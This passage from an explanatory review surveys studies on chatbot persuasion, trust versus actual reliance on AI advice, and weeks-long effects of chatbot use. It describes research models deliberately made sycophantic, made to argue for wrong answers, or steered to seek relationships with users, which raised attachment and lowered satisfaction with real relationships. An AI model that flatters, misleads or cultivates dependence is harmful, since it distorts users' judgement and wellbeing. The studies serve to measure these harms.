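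Havin and Kleinman (2025), in *Can (A)I Change Your Mind?*, found no advantage for conversation. They asked Israeli participants five yes-or-no policy questions, such as whether to tax fatty food. Fifty then read a paragraph by a GPT-4 system on each question, and another 50 discussed the questions with a similar system on Telegram, a messaging app. Readers changed 18.4 percent of their answers and chatters 19.2 percent. Havin and Kleinman interpret this as evidence that the two formats are equally persuasive. But even if all 250 answers in each group were independent, the true difference could be anywhere from about 6 points in favor of reading to 8 in favor of chatting, a range that just includes a 41 percent relative gain from chatting.

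The conversations in the two studies also differed. Hackenburg's models were told to persuade people, and some were told to use as much evidence as they could. The Telegram chatbot was assigned opinions at random, so it sometimes agreed with the participant from the start. A second model shortened its messages and matched them to the participant's style. If conversation persuades mainly because it lets an AI add information and answer objections, short, casual chats should have little advantage over a paragraph.

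That could also explain why interaction might strengthen one effect and weaken another. Both of Hackenburg's groups brought their own political opinions to the same issue, but in the conversation group the model could respond to what people disputed. In a conversation about a personal conflict, the user also adds facts that only they know, so the chatbot's verdict may influence them less than it influences someone who read a single paragraph. Hackenburg and colleagues are cautious about their own figures because people may not want to keep up a demanding political discussion with an AI outside a paid survey.

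### Do people rely on AI as much as they say they trust it?

Cheng and colleagues measured trust with ratings, but the danger of misplaced trust is that people act on bad advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) treats trust as a person's attitude toward a system and reliance as behavior, such as accepting or rejecting its advice. It recommends considering them separately because a person may trust a system highly without checking whether a particular piece of advice is good.

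Jones, Wong and colleagues measured both in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026). In their first experiment, 123 students answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and facts, then discussed five of them with GPT-4.5. The researchers told the model which answer to argue for. In the first four conversations, it argued for the correct answer every time with one group, half the time with another and never with a third. After each conversation, the students saw the correct answer.

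In the fifth conversation, the model always disagreed with the student's original answer. Afterward, students rated from 1 to 7 how likely they would be to follow its advice in a real situation.

| Model's record in the first four conversations | Would follow its advice (1 to 7) | Accepted its fifth answer |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 4.1 | 95% |
| Right half the time | 3.9 | 80% |
| Always wrong | 2.5 | 61% |

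The ratings ranked the three versions in the same order as the students' behavior did. They were much less useful for predicting how often students would follow the model, since most students who had seen it argue for four wrong answers still accepted its fifth wrong answer.

The contradiction is smaller than it looks. Each student had been very unsure about the last question, and Jones and colleagues estimate that about 40 percent would have switched answers by chance. The students also gave their ratings after learning the fifth answer, so some had just seen the model fail again and may have trusted it more when they accepted its advice than when they rated it. A later experiment used a question that each student had answered correctly and felt very sure about. When the model had always been wrong, 21 percent gave up their correct answer, not significantly more than chance would predict.

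Another 128 students got no feedback after each conversation. They accepted the fifth answer in 88 to 90 percent of cases, whatever the model's record, and their ratings of its reliability did not differ significantly. But students whose model had always been wrong thought it made more errors than did students whose model had always been right, so they had noticed some of its mistakes without relying on it less.

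In Cheng and colleagues' second vignette study, people who thought a human had written the reply trusted the writer's integrity 1.09 points more than those who thought an AI had written it. But the supposed source made no significant difference to how right they thought they were or how willing they were to repair the conflict. A label that lowers trust in an AI may therefore do little to reduce its influence.

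Trust ratings partly predict how individuals behave. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.425 between people's answers about trusting and relying on an AI and how often they followed its recommendations. That is close to Armitage and Conner's average of 0.47 for intentions and behavior. The kind of trust may matter. In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), trust in a chatbot's competence predicted whether people followed it, while the other kinds of trust in the questionnaire did not, though the evidence for the competence link was fairly weak (p = 0.040).

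### What changes over weeks of use

Some effects measured right after a conversation soon fade. Hackenburg and colleagues found that only 36 to 42 percent of GPT-4o's effect on participants' opinions remained a month later. Other effects may appear only after many conversations.

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) followed 981 people for four weeks in a trial by MIT and OpenAI. They asked everyone to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day and randomly assigned each person to one of nine combinations of format (text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice) and topic (personal, impersonal or the user's choice). The researchers measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use, meaning compulsive use that does harm.

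After adjustment for chat time, both voice groups ended the study slightly less lonely and less dependent than the text group. These advantages disappeared among people who used the chatbot longer each day. People who chatted more were also lonelier, more dependent and less sociable at the end, even after adjustment for their starting levels. But participants chose how long to chat, so the chatbot may have made them lonelier, or growing loneliness may have led them to use it more. The format also affected chat time, so the adjusted comparison between voice and text is less reliable than a simple comparison of the randomly assigned groups.

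On average, participants became slightly less lonely over the four weeks but spent less time with other people. The trial can't show whether ChatGPT caused either change, because everyone used it. Fang and colleagues mention holidays and the season as other possible causes. The trial also had no one-session group, so it doesn't measure how much a short test would have missed.

In Ibrahim and colleagues' 2026 trial, 1,364 Americans spent three weeks either using no chatbot or having 12 conversations with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o. The conversations covered situations in which approval could do harm, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. People with the sycophantic version rated their satisfaction with their real social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for those with the neutral version. They were also nearly as inclined to seek personal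 advice from the chatbot as from friends and family. They didn't spend less time with other people, so a study that measured only social contact would have found no effect.

In a separate short study, 500 people chatted for three turns with each version, and 54.6 percent most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. Those preferences did not indicate lower satisfaction with other people, but another of the team's studies, with 592 people, found an early sign of it. After one conversation, people who had talked to the sycophantic chatbot expected to need slightly more effort to be understood by a friend, partner or relative than people who had talked to the neutral one.

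In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) measured how reactions changed from one session to the next. They altered the internal activity of a Llama model to make it more or less likely to seek a relationship with the user, for example by sharing feelings and showing personal interest. 2,028 UK adults talked to one of five versions for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 had only one conversation and answered a final survey a month later.

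In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging, on a scale from 0 to 100, than the versions that avoided a relationship. By the twentieth session, the difference had shrunk to 4 points. The first session correctly showed which kind people found more engaging, but a company that chose a design based on that session alone would have overestimated its lasting advantage. Ratings of helpfulness barely differed between the two kinds at any time, so the first session predicted later differences in helpfulness better than differences in engagement.

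People's attachment grew while the appeal of the relationship-seeking versions declined. Kirk and colleagues asked people each week how sad they felt when their conversations ended. Reported sadness rose by an average of 1.92 points a week, and faster with more relationship-seeking versions. Four weeks of conversation did not discernibly improve people's psychological or social health.

The two long trials found opposite trends in how well understood people felt as they kept using a chatbot. This feeling increased over three weeks in Ibrahim and colleagues' trial, for both the sycophantic and the neutral version, but declined over four weeks in Kirk's. The trials used different models and topics. Ibrahim's team also asked about the feeling after each conversation, while Kirk's asked weekly and combined feeling understood with feeling connected to the AI, so the results may not contradict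 each other.

Most of the increase in sadness in Kirk's trial came in the final week, when participants were about to lose daily access to the chatbot. People who aren't about to lose access might never report that reaction, however attached they are.
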